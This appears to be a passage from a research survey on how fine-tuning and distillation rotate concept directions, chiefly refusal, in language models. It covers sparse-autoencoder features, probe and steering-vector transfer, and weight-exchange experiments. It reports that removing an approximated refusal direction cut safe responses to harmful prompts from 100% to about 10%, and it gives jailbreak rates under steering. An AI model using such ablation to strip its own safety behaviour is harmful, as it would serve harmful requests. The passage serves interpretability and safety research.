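How far the activations would drift in a longer run depends on whether successive updates push them in the same direction. If they do, a drift of 1.8% would grow to 36% over twenty times as many steps, an angle of about 20°. That is within the range of the distilled models, whose activations had cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 with the base models'. If the updates push in unrelated directions, the drift would grow to only about 8%, or 5°. The SimpleRL-Zoo comparison covers one checkpoint per run, so it can't distinguish these cases.

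### How a direction can turn while features stay in place

A concept direction can rotate even if the model keeps all its old features. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that approximates each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions,

x ≈ Σ_f z_f d_f + b,

where d_f is the fixed direction of feature f, z_f says how strongly it is active, and b is a constant. Taking the difference of the class means gives

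r ≈ Σ_f (z̄_1f − z̄_0f) d_f.

The direction r can turn even if no entry in the dictionary moves. For example, two features might have perpendicular d_f of length 1. If harmful prompts activate the first by 1 more than harmless prompts do, and after fine-tuning also activate the second by 0.6 more, r turns by 31°.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning works largely in this way. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and applied them to the chat versions. The variance that the dictionaries left unexplained rose by about 5% when the input changed from ordinary text to conversations, and by only another 2% to 3% when the model changed from base to chat.

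The activations had often changed more than that suggests. On the same ordinary text, the cosine between the two models' activations fell below 0.9 for 17.1% of tokens at middle depth and for about 13% at the early and late layers. Each model has 100 active features per token, and for those tokens the two models shared 18 to 67 of them, or 10% to 50% of all the features active in either. Some of the turnover may be trivial, because a feature ranked near 100th can drop out after a very small change.

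For refusal in Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 features that responded most to harmful prompts in the chat model and the 64 that did so in the base model. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined the features on each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing the chat list's approximation from the activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while removing the base list's approximation cut it only to about 70%.

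The chat model thus relies on features that the base dictionary already contained but that the base model used little for harmful prompts. This account is incomplete, because even the better combination had a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction (an angle of 59°). The team also recorded the base model at a newline and the chat model at the end of its chat template, so prompt format may explain some of the difference between the lists.

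Averages over all inputs can miss this kind of rotation because they don't show whether a change differs between the classes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) follows features through training with one fixed dictionary and defines a feature's drift as the change in its mean activation, which is such an average. The rotation can also occur while whole activations stay similar. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that raw activation vectors remain highly aligned even after substantial fine-tuning, but it also catalogues the individual features that the fine-tuning disrupted.

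### Refusal after different post-training methods

How a direction moves also depends on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests: plain supervised training, supervised training with written reasoning before each answer, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those the other methods produced. The directions from plain supervised training and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Gemma's late layers, the cosine between the plain supervised and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72, so the angle grew from 37° to 44°.

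The exact angles may be unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues divided each direction by the average length of the activations. Dividing by a single number leaves every cosine unchanged, so a few large coordinates may still dominate the cosines. Resampling the prompts within one model gave cosines above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where they fell to 0.7–0.8. Even a cosine of 0.9 is an angle of 26°, though some of this noise should cancel between models that see the same prompts. ORPO also required paired answers, so its training set was different, with 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000. The comparison between the two supervised methods is therefore cleaner.

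They also steered each model towards refusal along its own direction, at the layers where that direction was longest relative to the activations. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that produced a harmful answer and the accuracy on 200 MMLU questions, both before and after steering at the highest strength.

| Model and training | Harmful answers | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, plain supervised | 43% → 35% | 53% → 53% |
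| Gemma, with reasoning | 36% → 17% | 43% → 43% |
| Qwen, plain supervised | 33% → 6% | 59% → 30% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 32% → 31% | 65% → 59% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16% → 8% | 50% → 34% |

Training with reasoning made Gemma easier to steer and Qwen harder. Steering Llama at half that strength reduced its MMLU accuracy to between 0% and 4% after each of the three methods. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the collapse to an overlap between safety and general ability in Llama. But they didn't scale the strength to the length of the residual stream vector, which varies greatly between model families, so the push may have been larger relative to Llama's activations. They also measured a new direction for each model, so the results don't show how well a base model's steering vector would work in a successor.

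### Why a surviving probe doesn't vouch for the steering vector

Detection and steering favor different directions even within one model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of them,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ r,

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within a class. A small λ gives a direction that avoids unrelated variation, and a very large λ gives r itself. They compared the steering effects at equal side effects, measured by how much each direction changed the model's predictions on neutral text.

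Detection worked best when λ was close to the average variance per coordinate, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. The best steering direction was closer to r than the best detector was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For truthfulness, the best detector steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as r. Steering has to move activations toward those of the other class, which is the direction r points in.

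Sadeghi and Becker then transferred directions between three models of different families by fitting a linear map between their activations on neutral text. If h_B ≈ M h_A + c, a steering vector v becomes Mv. Transferring a probe w requires a map in the other direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + e, because its score w·h_A is then (Nᵀw)·h_B plus a constant. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's advantage over chance, and the transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the target vector's effect. The probe did better in 11 of 12 cases, but the AUC scale favors it by compressing differences near 1. Measured by d', the probes kept 65% to 79% and did better in 9 of 12. Under the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, nine cases were inconclusive.

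A base model and its successor share a coordinate system, so people usually reuse both probes and steering vectors without any map. Under the two rules, this can fail if fine-tuning rotates or rescales the space. Rotating the whole space should rotate a probe and a steering vector in the same way. Doubling one coordinate should double the steering vector's entry there and halve the probe's weight. Neither Sadeghi and Becker nor Tsatsos tested whether a steering vector survives distillation, because Sadeghi and Becker's pairs come from different families and Tsatsos measured no behavior.

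Fine-tuning can also change what a model does by writing along directions that a concept probe barely reads. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to train a rank-one addition to the MLP output matrix in each layer, with ten examples per task. The additions changed behavior effectively, but the directions they wrote along were poor detectors. Averaged over layers, these directions identified the concept in 70% to 74% of cases, compared with 66% to 68% for random directions and 93% to 97% for directions taken from probes.

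### Finding which weights caused a rotation

The size of a weight change does not reliably predict its effect on representations. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses a method from brain mapping to compare base and reasoning-trained models layer by layer. The representations moved most in a few places, while the weight changes were spread across the layers. The median rank correlation between weight change and representation change was −0.014 over twelve comparisons. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports the opposite for OLMo2-13B, where layers with larger weight changes had less similar activations (r = −0.79). But that model's weight changes grow with depth after the midpoint, and activations carry drift from all earlier layers, so the correlation doesn't identify which layer caused the drift.

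Exchanging weights between the two models is a more direct test. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) explains that this has an advantage over exchanging activations, because a patched activation brings along everything that earlier layers computed, whereas a component with exchanged weights still works on the stream it receives.

Let A be the base model and B its successor, and divide the weights into the gains, the query-key weights, the output projections and all the rest. The rest includes W_V and the MLPs. As in any comparison of matrices, both models should first have their input-norm gains folded in. The gain's part can still be separated afterwards. For coordinate j, stack column j of all the matrices that the norm feeds into one long column, a_j for model A and b_j for model B. The factor

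k_j = (a_j·b_j) / (a_j·a_j)

is the single rescaling that brings a_j closest to b_j. Scaling A's columns by k_j transfers the change that a gain could have made, and the remainder belongs to the matrices. Output norms, and the norms on queries and keys, keep their own gains.

Changes to W_V and W_O can also cancel each other, since doubling one and halving the other leaves a head's output the same. This can't explain why W_O grew by about 40% in DeepSeek's distilled models, because the size of W_V hardly changed.

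Taking each of four groups of weights from either A or B gives 16 combinations. Each combination needs one pass over the test prompts and no training, so XSTest's 450 prompts would require 7,200 runs per pair of models. For each combination, the researcher computes r from the raw stream, scales it by A's standard deviations and measures its angle to A's direction, r_A. Angles have no sign, so two groups that turn r in opposite directions would both appear to contribute. The projection r·e avoids this, where e is the unit vector perpendicular to r_A in the plane of r_A and r_B. The projection grows as r turns towards r_B and becomes negative if r turns the other way.

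A second set of runs fixes the attention weights in every layer to A's. The query and key weights then have no effect, so exchanging only those must give a rotation of exactly zero, which provides a check on the code. When the output projections are exchanged, the difference in rotation between the runs with free and fixed attention weights is the part caused by later heads attending to different positions.

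Some combinations may break the model. *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026), which exchanges fine-tuned components in image generators, warns that swapping parts that were trained together can disrupt generation. A rotation in a broken model is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning, so each combination's next-token loss on ordinary text should be close to that of A and B. Repeating the measurement with Tsatsos's control directions would show whether a group of weights rotates the safety direction in particular or directions in general.

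### Why single exchanges need not add up

Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts differ by 2 along one direction before an attention head. The head puts 0.2 more attention on an alarming word in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, and its output projection writes that word's contribution as a vector of length 1, perpendicular to the first direction. Fine-tuning raises the difference in attention to 0.6 by changing the query-key weights, and lengthens the written vector to 1.4 by changing W_O.

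| Taken from the successor | Attention difference | Length written | Added class difference | Rotation of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0° |
| Query-key weights | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 11.0° |
| W_O | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.28 | 2.3° |
| Both | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.84 | 17.1° |

The rotations of r from the single exchanges add up to 13.3°, but all the changes together turn r by 17.1°. W_O contributes 2.3° when measured by putting the successor's version into the base model, and 6.1° when measured by removing that version from the successor, because the longer vector has more effect once the head attends to the right word.

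The separate effects of two changes can also add up to more than their combined effect. If a head attends equally to two tokens, and a new gain and a new W_Q each raise the same token's score by 3, either change alone lifts that token's share of attention from 50% to 95%. The two separate gains add up to 90 points, but making both changes lifts the share to only 99.8%, a gain of about 50 points. Nief and colleagues found something similar in models that had learned invented facts about films. In some cases, using the fine-tuned weights at either the first actor's name or the last token was enough, while in others both were necessary.

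The leftover is the interaction,

I = v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(0),

where v is the measured effect with both changes, with one of them or with neither. In the table it is 3.8°. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), on robot-control models, averages this quantity over many settings of the other components. Shapley values instead divide the total completely, by averaging each component's effect over every order in which the components could be added. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses them to split a head's importance between queries, keys and values. In the example they assign 12.9° to the query-key weights and 4.2° to W_O. These figures add up to 17.1° but hide the interaction, so it should be reported next to them.

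The interaction is nearly negligible when both changes are small, because it is a product of the two. If both changes in the example were a hundredth as large, the interaction would make up about 0.3% of the added class difference. Single exchanges should therefore be adequate for most reinforcement-learning checkpoints, but not for distilled models.

### What researchers have exchanged so far

No published study appears to have carried out this design for concept directions. Gupta and colleagues came closest by swapping attention patterns, but they measured answers rather than angles. Nief and colleagues measured fact recall, and *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* scored its layer swaps on benchmarks, where most changes were marginal. *How Do DiTs Denoise?* exchanges the query-key weights separately from the value, output and MLP weights. Images made with the new query-key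 weights stayed close to the original style, while those made with the other new weights moved towards the fine-tuned style.

*Representations in Motion* (2026) measures how patching attention heads affects both rotation and behavior. Patching more of the most influential heads, up to 30, increased both effects, while patching random heads had almost no effect on either. The paper concludes that the two effects may share a cause, but does not claim that rotation produces the behavior. Patching whole heads also doesn't show whether their query-key weights, output projections or inputs are responsible.

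The enlarged output projections are an obvious candidate for the cause of the rotation in the distilled models that Tsatsos tested. For three of his four base models, He and Cao found that W_O was about 40% larger after distillation, while the direction of the gains had barely changed. But a large rotation doesn't require W_O to grow. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, W_O shrank by 9% along with the other matrices, and the safety direction still turned by 33.6°. Multiplying the base model's W_O by 1.4 and measuring the angle again would show how much of the distilled models' rotation the growth alone can produce.
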